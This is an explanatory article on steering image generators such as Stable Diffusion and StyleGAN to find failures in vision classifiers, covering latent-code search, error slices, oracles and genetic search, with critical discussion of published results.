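# Steering image generators to find model failures without labelled failure examples

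## How an image generator can be used to look for failures

An image generator is a model that turns random numbers, usually together with a text description, into a picture. Software testers use such generators to look for mistakes in other vision models by altering a generated picture little by little until the model under test gives a wrong answer about it. They do not need examples of earlier mistakes, so the method also works on a model whose weaknesses nobody has catalogued.

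Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tried this on pizzas. They took Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that draws from a text prompt, and fine-tuned it on the pizza photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes. They then drew 100 pizzas with it. The classifier under test, a network named VGG19bn, labelled 73 of them correctly. For each of the 73, a search program made small random changes to the noise behind the picture, redrew it, kept the variants on which "pizza" had the weakest lead over other labels, and repeated this up to 250 times. In 71 cases the classifier's label changed. Those 71 pictures were only candidate failures, because no person had yet checked that they still showed pizza. Two people then looked at each one, and 65 still counted as pizza. On teddy bears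 the same procedure produced 86 candidates, of which people judged only 39 to still be teddy bears.

### Two uses of a generator

In the pizza example, the generator was a tool for testing the classifier. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used a generator the same way but changed the prompt and sampled the noise at random. They tested a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. It labelled 0.0014% of the images generated from "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" as "bee". Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the rate to 0.72%. They generated about 1.4 million images with the first prompt to collect 20 of these errors, but needed only 2,800 with the second.

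Other researchers look for failures in the generator itself. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) count a picture as a failure if it does not match its prompt, and they use a classifier only to measure this. When they requested "a photo of a cat tracking bears", 96% of the pictures had no cat.

The literature often conflates these two uses, which is easy to do because of how a generator works.

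### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training starts from a real image $x_0$, which to the computer is a long array of numbers, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. The standard recipe, which *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) sets out compactly, is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon .$$

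The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When it equals 0.25, for instance, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise. Training adjusts a network's weights until the network predicts $\epsilon$ well from $x_t$ and the step number $t$.

Drawing a new picture runs this in reverse:

1. The program starts from pure noise, $x_T$.
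2. The network predicts the noise in the current array. Solving the formula above for $x_0$ then gives a rough estimate of the finished image.
3. The program does not jump to that estimate. It moves to a slightly less noisy array $x_{t-1}$ that fits the estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. In the version that *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes, only the last step goes without fresh noise.
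4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often hundreds of times, until the noise is gone.

If a tester fixes the starting noise and any noise added during generation, the generator produces the same picture every time. The tester can then change one thing and see its effect.

Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on compressed arrays instead. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder expands it again. Generating an image from scratch needs only the decoder, which is applied after the diffusion is finished. Stable Diffusion has this design. A 512 × 512 colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers, while the latent code, the array of noise from which Stable Diffusion builds it, has 16,384. Even so, one picture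 took Maryam and colleagues about 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds with an older kind of generator, which is a serious drawback for a search that has to generate thousands.

In a text-to-image model, another network turns the prompt into arrays of numbers, and cross-attention layers feed these into every denoising step to guide what the model draws. Other generators take a class number instead of a text prompt. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting pictures and 1.4 while altering them, which allowed the altered pictures to drift further from the prompt "pizza".

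The older kind of generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It is trained as a pair of networks, in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first network produces an image in a single pass, without denoising. Testers often use StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In StyleGAN, an 8-layer network converts the random latent code into a second array, the style code, which controls every layer of the 18-layer network that builds the image. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) notes that changing the style code at different layers alters details at different scales, so a tester can change coarse or fine features separately.

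### Where to steer, and toward what

All of these generators fit one formula,

$$x = G(z, c, w),$$

where $x$ is the picture, $z$ the latent code, $c$ the prompt or class, and $w$ the generator's weights, including those of any network attached to it. Each symbol is a place to steer. The pizza search changed $z$. The flower changed $c$. A tester can also leave both alone and adjust $w$, usually by training a small added network while the original weights stay frozen. The formula hides the work between input and output, and steering can enter there too, by changing single denoising steps or the values passing between a GAN's layers.

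The goal takes one more line. Write $f$ for the tested model and $O$ for the oracle, meaning whatever settles the correct answer: a person, a rule or another model. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, define a failing test as an input on which the two differ. With a generator as the instrument, the task is then to find $z$, $c$ or $w$ such that

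$$f(x) \neq O(x), \qquad x = G(z, c, w).$$

A person cannot check every image that a search program generates. The program therefore treats each image as showing what the prompt requested, $O(x) = c$, and looks for images where $f(x) \neq c$.

The generator can also be the model being tested. It fails when the picture does not show what the prompt requested, or $O(x) \neq c$. Again, nobody can look at every picture, so a classifier stands in for the oracle. The program assumes $f(x) = O(x)$ and looks for $f(x) \neq c$, the same inequality as before. Both searches stop when a classifier disagrees with a prompt, and that disagreement alone does not show whether the classifier or the generator was wrong.

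Liu and colleagues were looking for generator failures, but most of the pictures their first classifiers flagged were classifier errors. Wiles and colleagues had the opposite worry, that failures they attributed to the classifier were the generator's. Their generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, while the classifier's baseline failure rates on their three chosen classes ran from 0.11% to 0.93%. Since a wrongly drawn picture would normally count as a classifier failure too, the generator must have done better than its average on those classes, or have drawn objects closely related to the right ones, which the failure count excluded. The rates don't show how many of the remaining failures were the generator's. For example, bees sit on flowers more often than flies do, so a generator that learned from web pictures might well draw a bee when the prompt mentions a fly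 on a flower. Wiles and colleagues checked 30 real photographs for each of two search queries, "fly" and "fly on flower", and the number labelled "bee" rose from zero to two, which is only weak evidence that the classifier itself mistakes flies on flowers for bees.

### What the tester can reach

How a search proceeds depends on access. White-box access means that the tester has a model's weights and can compute gradients: for every number in $z$, how much a small change would raise or lower a loss $L$, such as the classifier's confidence in "pizza". Classifier and generator are both differentiable, so the chain rule carries the answer back from one through the other,

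$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

and the program moves $z$ a little in the direction that lowers $L$. With a diffusion model the first factor runs through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Black-box access means that the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, and has to try variants and keep the better ones.

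A search may need different levels of access to the generator and the classifier. Maryam and colleagues used only the classifier's output scores, but they had to set the generator's noise directly, which a web service that accepts only text would not allow. Wiles and colleagues treated both models as black boxes, so they could have used such a service. However, they had to generate many images, and they note that using gradients could make failures more frequent.

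Steering can also be either instance-level, done separately for each image, or global, learned once and applied to every image. The pizza search was instance-level because it started afresh for each pizza. The usual tool for global control is ControlNet, a trainable network attached to a frozen diffusion model. It is trained on images paired with a prompt and a control signal, such as the outline the image should follow. Training a global control for "make this detector fail" in the same way would require many images already marked as failures of that detector, which a tester doesn't have at the start. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* by training the added network anew for each image.

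Instance-level steering produces single examples. A phrase like "it is on a flower" is closer to a global control because it can be applied to any number of flies, so we can measure a failure rate for a group that people can describe.

### Why changing pixels was not enough

A much easier way to make a classifier fail is to use an adversarial example, which usually means a real photograph with a small change to each pixel. An optimiser chooses the changes so that the classifier's label flips, and the tester caps them, typically at 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel on ImageNet. People can hardly see changes this small, so the correct answer stays the same and nobody has to check the result.

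But the cap that keeps the correct answer from changing also limits the test to measuring a model's sensitivity to tiny changes. The test cannot make larger changes of the kind found in deployment, such as clouding the sky behind a palace or turning a mug so that its handle points the other way.

Dunn and colleagues deliberately built faulty classifiers. One learned from images of castles and palaces in which clear skies were labelled "palace" and cloudy skies "castle". They then steered a GAN by adding small numbers to the outputs of its first six layers until the classifier's label flipped, and checked whether the sky had changed. The sky visibly changed in 67% of the tests that began with a palace and 73% of those that began with a castle. For a classifier that told mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, only 15% of tests from one starting class and 16% from the other exposed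 the fault. The researchers judged the images themselves and acknowledge some subjectivity. They give a figure of zero for pixel methods, based on the cap rather than an experiment.

In their other comparison, an experiment, they took two classifiers hardened by training on pixel attacks and gave them tests made against a different model, EfficientNet-B4. The hardened classifiers answered correctly on 56% and 53% of the pixel tests but only 27% and 24% of the GAN-steered ones, so the training had helped less against steered images. Part of this gap may come from mislabelled tests. In the group's earlier work, people judged that about 80% of steered images kept their label, so up to a fifth of the steered images here may have had the wrong expected answer. Excluding that fifth would raise 27% to at most 34%, still far below 56%. The gap was smaller for tests made against an ordinary ResNet-50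 (36% and 32% against 25% and 22%), and the same correction would cut it to about five points. The evidence that generators find different faults is therefore good, but it depends mainly on the EfficientNet-B4 tests.

Weissl and colleagues acknowledge that pixel attacks remain the right tool for measuring robustness to tiny changes. But these attacks have a further limit when testing behaviour on plausible new images, because the tests can only be as varied as the photographs they start from. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about DeepXplore, a pixel-level testing tool from 2017, and its successors.

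Testers adopted image generators as the generators improved. In 2020 Kang, Feldt and Yoo searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a simple generator that works well on handwritten digits and poorly on photographs. Dunn's group used GANs in 2021, and Wiles and colleagues used a prompt-based search in 2022. Maryam and colleagues describe their study as the first to use Stable Diffusion in a search of this kind for image classifiers. GANs are still in use. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tests classifiers with StyleGAN-type generators on very small images, including digits and clothing.

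## What counts as a failure and what labelled failures are needed for

Before steering a generator, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure. One option is to start from labelled failures, which are images where someone has already recorded that the model went wrong, and how. Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can get these by running the model on them and keeping the ones where its answer differs from the label. A method that starts from an ordinary labelled test set therefore depends on labelled failures, even if nobody set out to collect them.

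Testers use labelled failures to train a search program or control network on what failures look like, to group known errors into error slices, and to measure how often an oracle is right. An error slice is a group of inputs that people can describe, such as black dogs, on which the model fails unusually often. Testers can train a search without labelled failures and can sometimes find slices without them, but measuring how often an oracle is right always requires some images for which people have decided the correct answers.

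### Teaching a search what failure looks like

The pizza search needed no earlier failures because the lead of "pizza" over the other labels already measured how close each picture came to being a failure. Similarly, Weissl and colleagues call their control network "dataset-free" because it learns from the tested model's response to each generated image.

Measuring failure without labelled examples is harder when the generator is the model under test. Liu and colleagues could use a classifier because they were looking for missing objects. But no standard score falls steadily as a defect such as a sixth finger appears, so developers still collect labelled failures of generators. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026) provides 30,000 images from four text-to-image generators, with a box around each defect and labels for its type, reason and importance. A detector built with this data located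 defects better than leading commercial vision-language models, which suggests that the labels contain information that general-purpose judge models lack.

Another option is to create failures deliberately. *What to Show and How to Show* describes F-GPS (Failure-Guided Preference Supervision), which breaks recurring diffusion-model mistakes down into small visual programs. Running these programs produces an image with a chosen mistake and leaves the rest of the content unchanged. F-GPS was tested only on written text inside images, where a program might, for example, swap two letters on a shop sign. Nobody has to label the result, because the program introduced the mistake. Training a generator with such images made it follow prompts better. But F-GPS can only produce more examples of mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so it is a way to repair known failures and gives little help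 in finding unknown ones.

### Grouping errors into slices

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal definition of the task. The tester has a trained model $f$ and a validation set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of training, and looks for groups $S$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid S=1\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]+\epsilon .$$

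Here $\ell$ is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the group must be worse than average. Both sides depend on the correct label $Y$, so the tester can't compute either one without labels. The training images have labels, but a deep network usually gets nearly all of them right, which leaves few errors to group.

Current methods still work this way. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters the validation images that the model got wrong. *HiBug2* (2025) searched 850 labelled images per ImageNet class.

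Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, connected slices to image generators. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the validation set. For each image $i$, record $s_i=+1$ if the answer was right and $s_i=-1$ if it was wrong.
2. Convert each image into an array of numbers $v_i$ with CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog".
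3. For each class, fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is the flat boundary that best separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. Find a caption that describes the wrong side of the boundary.
5. Use that caption, or the direction itself, to generate new images.

The boundary in step 3 comes from minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\!\big(0,\;1-s_i(u\cdot v_i+b)\big).$$

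The vector $u$ is perpendicular to the boundary, $b$ shifts the boundary, and $C$ sets the penalty for images on the wrong side. A new image gets the score $u\cdot v+b$, and the more negative the score, the more the image resembles those the model got wrong.

To choose a caption, the program starts with a general phrase with CLIP array $r$, such as "a photo of a cat", and many specific versions of it, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". It subtracts $r$ from each specific array $c$, rescales the difference to length 1, and picks the caption whose difference has the most negative score. Subtracting $r$ removes what the captions share, so the score depends only on the added words. The tester can then give the caption to Stable Diffusion as a prompt. If a diffusion model accepts CLIP arrays directly, the tester can skip the caption and give the model $r$ rotated a little towards $-u$.

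Jain and colleagues first tried this on a failure they had planted. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on celebrity photographs that included four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Its accuracy was about 90% on the common groups, but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men. These two groups made up 33% of the images and 89% of those the SVM flagged as errors.

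They also trained classifiers on 20 broad categories, each with one subtype made scarce, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method's top caption named the scarce subtype in 80% of the categories. This is a good result, but the test is easier than it looks because the method chose from only five subtypes and would have been right 20% of the time by guessing.

They then looked for failures that nobody had planted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method picked out black dogs and white cats on grass. The classifier did worst on images steered in the "hard" direction, better on neutral ones and best on images steered the opposite way. Retraining its last layer on 100 images per class generated from the hard captions raised its accuracy on the real photographs closest to those captions more than retraining on generic generated images did. Overall accuracy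 fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.8%.

In chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the SVM picked out blurrier and darker images, many of them taken from front to back. The usual back-to-front view needs a patient who is well enough to stand, so the classifier may have been using the view as a sign of illness. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. The SVM flagged 28.1% of the class, but the classifier was wrong on only 12.6%, so it must have been right on more than half of the flagged images. A slice can narrow the search for failures, but each image in it still has to be checked.

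The formula for the boundary sums over the validation images, so $u$ does not depend on what the model would do on any other image. If the validation set has no cats in snow, the method cannot learn that the model fails on them. The images it generates at the end are new, but they target a failure pattern already present in the validation set. Having few examples of a failure is less serious than having none. When Jain and colleagues gave the validation faces the same four-to-one imbalance as the training faces, the SVM had fewer errors to learn from but still picked out gender.

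The method has two further limits. Its one flat boundary per class captures only the most prominent pattern of error, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs a model that fails often enough. Their full CIFAR-10 classifier was right 93% of the time and made too few errors for the main experiment, so they used a weaker one trained on a fifth of the data. The better the tested model, the fewer errors the method can learn from, yet testers most need help finding rare failures in good models.

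A later method, described in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023), still needs labelled failures. Chegini and Feizi found them by running each model on 30,000 labelled validation photographs. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy would get about 7,000 of these wrong, and the method used half of the failures. ChatGPT listed unusual backgrounds for each ImageNet class, such as a desert for a sea lion. CLIP then matched each of the model's failures to one of these backgrounds, and Stable Diffusion generated images of the object in the most frequently matched backgrounds. "Few-shot" in the title refers to these generated images, about five per failure.

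Chegini and Feizi retrained the last layer of each model on the new pictures and tested it on the other half of its failures, where its accuracy had been zero by construction. For the ResNet-50, accuracy rose to 27%. Pictures generated from the class name alone raised it to 11%, so the backgrounds account for about 16 points, which is good evidence that they matter. They claim a gain of more than 21% for all models, but their full results show 16% for one DenseNet and 13% for one SwAV model. The background assigned to any one failure is weak evidence of its cause, because CLIP had to choose from the list of unusual backgrounds even when the model got the photograph wrong for some other reason.

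Testers can use a generator to find slices without labelled photographs, because the prompt can supply both the group and the expected answer. Wiles and colleagues did this when they compared flies with flies on flowers. *FailureAtlas* (2025) applies the idea to text-to-image models, where the tester can write a prompt for any group instead of relying on a fixed dataset. This is difficult because there are very many possible prompts and each image is slow to generate.

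*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only a classifier's output probabilities. A diffusion model generates images from a prompt, the classifier returns its probability for a chosen class, and language models rewrite the prompt to raise that probability. The words that remain describe what the classifier associates with the class. If the best prompts for a class of water birds kept mentioning the sea, a tester might suspect that the classifier would fail on water birds in a forest. This would only be a hypothesis, since a high probability for one class is not an error. Carnemolla and colleagues used two standard labelled datasets to test how well the descriptions work for slice discovery.

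### Measuring whether the oracle is right

Two oracles can agree and both be wrong, so agreement cannot replace a comparison with correct answers. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) had to make this comparison when it used small classifiers to check whether generated faces had the intended features. On labelled photographs, these classifiers and those for the paper's other datasets were right 94.5% of the time on average, but the one for wavy hair was right only 70.8% of the time.

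They then looked at ten photographs that were labelled as showing eyeglasses and wavy hair but that the checkers had rejected. One had no glasses and four had no wavy hair, so half of the checkers' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Label errors like these distort an oracle's measured accuracy, and checking the disagreements for a few minutes can change the result considerably.

This needs few labels compared with the thousands used in slice discovery. If a person inspects 30 candidate failures chosen at random and accepts all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the remaining candidates are false. The labels have to come from images that the search produces, because a judge model's accuracy on ordinary photographs may not carry over to images that a program has steered towards the edge of a class.

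Checking a slice takes much more work than checking a single image. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for slices in object detection and segmentation. They ran five models on more than 12,000 labelled images, and three senior researchers studied the errors and wrote 42 descriptions of what went wrong. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to descriptions. On this benchmark, 73% of their own method's top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Both figures may be optimistic, because the benchmark replaces every model error outside the 42 descriptions with the correct answer, and a real tester has no way to remove those errors.

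### Signals that need no labelled failures

A tester without labelled failures needs another signal to guide the search. The usual signal is the class or prompt used to generate the image, but this doesn't match the image when the generator draws something else or when steering changes the object, as it did with many of the teddy bears. The mismatch can also hide failures, because if a generated pizza has turned into a pie and the classifier still outputs "pizza", the program records a correct answer.

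Another signal of failure is a change in the tested model's own prediction. The tester starts from any image, alters it in a way that should not affect the correct answer, and checks whether the prediction changes. The tester does not need to know what the image shows, but the alteration must actually leave the correct answer unchanged. This method cannot detect a model that was wrong from the start and stayed wrong, and a changed prediction may have gone from wrong to right. The pizza search avoided this last problem by starting only from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, but this excluded the other pictures, some of which may have been real failures.

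A search can also look for images on which the tested model is uncertain, but this misses errors made with confidence. In Jain and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the images with the lowest confidence did not show the blurry, dark pattern that the SVM found. In their face experiment, confidence was worse than the SVM at picking out old women and young men. A tester who relies on confidence can therefore miss a whole slice, though low confidence may still be a good guide to single errors, which these experiments did not test. A search for uncertainty can also flag images that are not failures, because a model may be right to be uncertain about a picture that people also find ambiguous.

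Disagreement among several models has a firmer logical basis, because if an image has one correct answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. But models often fail on the same images. Chegini and Feizi compared pairs of models from a set of 40 ImageNet models, dividing the number of images both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This ratio was typically above 80% within a family of similar models and stayed above 40% across all of them. It is an upper limit on the share of failures that disagreement misses, since two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. Mozumder and colleagues found that three models shared 36.3% of their 932 failures on generated images of insects. Many of the shared errors were flower labels, such as "daisy" for a moth sitting on a daisy. A search for disagreement would miss such an image if all three models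 answered "daisy".

### Using a written requirement as the oracle

*RBT4DNN* replaces the single correct answer with a rule of the form "if the image shows this, the model shall do that". One of its 23 rules comes from the Virginia traffic code: if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the driving model must not accelerate. The "if" part becomes the prompt for the image generator, and the "then" part becomes the test, which here only checks that the model's acceleration output is not above zero.

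With prompting alone, the general-purpose generator Flux drew cars driving the wrong way and shifted the camera angle, so Mozumder and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for each rule on training images that met the rule's "if" part. They needed labels for features such as lanes and distances, but no labelled failures. Software supplied most of these feature labels.

The models broke 17 of the 19 rules in the main experiment at least once. The researchers inspected 30 failing images for each of the ten cases with the most failures and reported false positive rates below 11.5%. These rates are shares of all tests, including those the model passed, so a low rate doesn't mean that most reported failures are real. One rule required the model to accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 metres ahead. Its false positive rate was 11.3%, but all 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle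 within 10 metres, so probably none of the reported failures for this rule were real. The researchers then removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and it was also a false positive.

The insect rule has the same problem in a milder form. The researchers estimate a false positive rate of 2.3%, and the models failed at most 6.3% of the tests. If the 2.3% is also a share of all tests, more than a third of the reported insect failures were false.

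The rule itself can also be at fault. Another rule required the driving model to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The model broke it very often, but the red lights in the images were far down the road. The researchers suggest adding a distance to the rule. Rules also leave a lot untested. The one for birds accepts any of 59 bird labels, so a classifier that labelled every hen a pelican would pass.

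| Signal | What it assumes | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The class or prompt is the right answer | The generator drew what the prompt requested, and steering did not change it | Blames the tested model for a badly drawn or altered picture; hides an error when the object has changed and the model still gives the old label |
| The tested model's prediction changes | The first prediction was right, and the alteration left the correct answer alone | Treats a real change in the object as a failure; misses errors that were there from the start |
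| The tested model is uncertain | The model is less confident where it is wrong | Misses confident errors; flags pictures that people also find ambiguous |
| Several models disagree | The image has one correct answer, and the models make different mistakes | Misses errors that the models share; does not identify which model is wrong |
| The output breaks a written requirement | The picture meets the "if" part, and the rule describes what people want | Reports false failures when the picture or the rule is wrong; misses every error the rule allows |

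## Searching latent codes by trial and selection

A tester who has settled on a signal of failure still needs a way to change the image until the signal appears. If the tested model returns output scores but no gradients, the usual way is trial and selection. A search program does the following:

1. It draws one or more latent codes and renders each as an image.
2. It gives the images to the tested model and turns the outputs into a score.
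3. It keeps the codes with the best scores.
4. It makes new codes by adding random changes to the survivors (mutation) or by joining parts of two survivors (crossover).
5. It repeats from step 2 until an image fails or the budget runs out.

### A genetic search over diffusion noise

The pizza search works this way. Later papers call it GIFTbench. Maryam and colleagues built it so that they could run one search on several kinds of generator and compare the results. It scores an image $x$ by the lead of the expected label over its strongest rival,

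$$F(x) = f_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} f_i(x).$$

If the classifier gives 0.7 to "pizza" and 0.2 to "plate", the score is the difference, 0.5. The search lowers this score, and a negative value means the label has changed. The score is a surrogate loss, a number the program can compute as a stand-in for "this is a real failure".

Each round has 25 codes, all descended from one starting code. The program keeps the best ten and makes 15 new ones. For each new code, it picks two survivors, cuts both at the same random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other (single-point crossover). It then adds noise, $z' = z + \delta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\delta$ is the step size, and clamps each number in the code to the range that normal codes cover. The program doubles $\delta$ after a round without improvement and resets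 it to its starting value once the score improves again.

Maryam and colleagues measured that range on 1,000 random codes and tried starting steps of a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of it. For standard normal codes the range is about 11, so the steps would be about 0.001 and 0.01. They drew 100 starting images per generator and task. The table shows how many of the images' correct labels the search changed.

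| Task | GAN, small step | Diffusion, small step | GAN, large step | Diffusion, large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 96 of 99 | 87 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 36 of 84 | 66 of 95 | 83 of 84 | 95 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46 of 69 | 78 of 87 | 69 of 69 | 87 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 85 of 85 | 86 of 87 | 85 of 85 | 87 of 87 |
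| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 87 of 99 | 71 of 73 | 99 of 99 | 73 of 73 |

With the large step, nearly every search succeeded. The digit classifier failed just as often as the ImageNet classifier, although their reported accuracies were 99.46% and 75%. The number of failures found this way is therefore almost useless for judging how good a classifier is. The number of rounds needed is slightly more informative. Starting from diffusion images with the large step, the search took an average of 27 rounds on digits, 13 on pizzas and 7 on teddy bears.

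Any procedure that keeps the best of many tries will make some progress, even if its changes are made without knowing the goal. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked participants to reproduce a target image by prompting an image generator, with five attempts each. Their last image was closer to the target than their first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A program that rewrote the first prompt the same number of times without knowing the target achieved more than half of the participants' improvement.

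Maryam and colleagues compared generators only with each other, but their counts allow a rough comparison with blind sampling. Before any search, the classifier mislabelled 27 of the 100 starting pizzas, or about one in four. With the small step, the search averaged 84 rounds of 25 pictures per start, or more than 2,000 pictures for each label change. The large step needed about 300. Blind sampling therefore needed far fewer pictures per candidate failure, although some of those 27 pictures may have been badly drawn pizzas. A search is a better use of pictures when failures are very rare. Wiles and colleagues saw flies labelled "bee" at a rate of 0.0014%, and at that rate one error takes about 70,000 random pictures. A search also produces a matched pair, a picture that the classifier gets right and an altered version that it gets wrong, which makes it easier to see which differences mattered.

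### Why careless noise ruins images

A diffusion generator is trained to start from standard normal noise, in which each number has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a code is the sum of its squared numbers, so a code of 16,384 numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Nearly all random codes have lengths between 126 and 130.

Suppose a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a code twenty times, each time building on the last result. The variances of independent noise add up, so the variance becomes

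$$1 + 20 \times 0.3^2 = 2.8,$$

and the length becomes $\sqrt{2.8 \times 16{,}384} \approx 214$. No random draw comes anywhere near this, so the generator never met such a code in training. The denoising network is set to remove noise with a standard deviation of 1 and receives noise with a standard deviation of 1.67. The excess tends to stay in the picture as grain, blotches or garish colours.

The score doesn't prevent this, because a ruined picture lowers the classifier's confidence in "pizza" just as a confusing pizza does. Selection can therefore even favour codes that are too long.

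The remedy is to mix the old code with fresh noise $e$ and rescale the result,

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,e}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}}.$$

At $s = 0.3$, the numerator has variance $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.58} \approx 0.76$ brings the variance back to 1, and the step becomes $z' \approx 0.92z + 0.39e$. The length stays at about 128 however many times the program repeats the step. Without the division, the length would shrink to about 97 after one step, which is also far from anything in training.

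Rescaling to the right length does not keep the picture the same, however. Each step at $s = 0.3$ leaves a correlation of 0.92 with the previous code, so after twenty steps the correlation with the original is $0.92^{20}$, or about 0.2. The picture should still be well formed, but it may show a different pizza or no pizza at all. With $s = 0.05$ the correlation after twenty steps is still 0.97, so a tester who wants to preserve the object should take small steps as well as rescaling.

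GIFTbench adds noise without rescaling. This does little harm at first, because twenty steps of 0.01 raise the variance to only 1.002. But $\delta$ doubles whenever the search stalls, so five stalled rounds in a row raise it from 0.01 to about 0.3, and twenty steps of that size would raise the variance to 2.8. Standard normal codes range from roughly −5.3 to 5.3, and only about 25 of the 16,384 numbers in a code with variance 2.8 would fall outside that range. Clamping therefore removes single extreme values but leaves a code that is too long overall almost unchanged. Maryam and colleagues report that clamping was essential for valid images in preliminary experiments, which makes sense if $\delta$ sometimes doubled many more than five times.

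Crossover avoids this problem because it copies numbers from two codes without changing them. In GIFTbench, the two parents are also slight variants of the same starting code, so combining them does not splice two unrelated pictures.

### Mixing two classes

With StyleGAN, a tester can mix codes that the generator produced instead of adding noise. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) does this with a tool named Mimicry. Mimicry needs a StyleGAN that accepts a class label and was trained on the same data as the classifier.

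Suppose the tester wants to test the class "tiger shark". Mimicry draws a style code $w_0$ for that class, renders it and checks that the classifier agrees. It then reads off the classifier's second choice, say "hammerhead shark", and draws a style code $w_g$ for that class. A style code has one part for each layer of the generator, and Mimicry blends the two codes layer by layer,

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_{0,l} + (1-\kappa_l)\, w_{g,l}.$$

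In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last layers control colour. Mimicry could therefore give the tiger shark the hammerhead's colouring without changing the tiger shark's outline.

An evolutionary program searches for the weights $\kappa_l$, starting from random ones. One of its two goals is to minimise

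$$\frac{|p_0 - p_g|}{p_0 + p_g},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_g$ are the classifier's confidences in the original and the target class. Confidences of 0.48 and 0.44 give about 0.04. The other goal is to find weights unlike those already tried. On CIFAR-10 this second goal pushed the weights towards 0 and 1, so that Mimicry mostly swapped whole layers. Without it, the blends were more even. If another class becomes the classifier's second choice along the way, Mimicry switches its target to that class.

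The score is best at an exact tie, so Mimicry looks for images near the decision boundary, where the classifier gives two labels nearly equal confidence. These images may fall on either side of the boundary, so Weißl and colleagues report how close the images came to a tie and give no misclassification rate. A tie can also be misleading, because the score is still perfect if the two sharks get 0.1 each and a third class gets 0.8. The distance that Weißl and colleagues report reveals this, because it compares the classifier's confidences with an even split of 0.5 for each shark. They also report an escape ratio, the share of final images for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two labels.

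The Mimicry study tested the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-50-2, on five datasets. It searched for ten boundary images per class, with up to 15,000 classifier predictions allowed for each image. On ImageNet it used only ten classes, all fish or birds. It compared Mimicry with Sinvad, the variational-autoencoder search that Kang, Feldt and Yoo published in 2020, and with DeepJanus, which moves the control points of a vector drawing and so works only on simple images.

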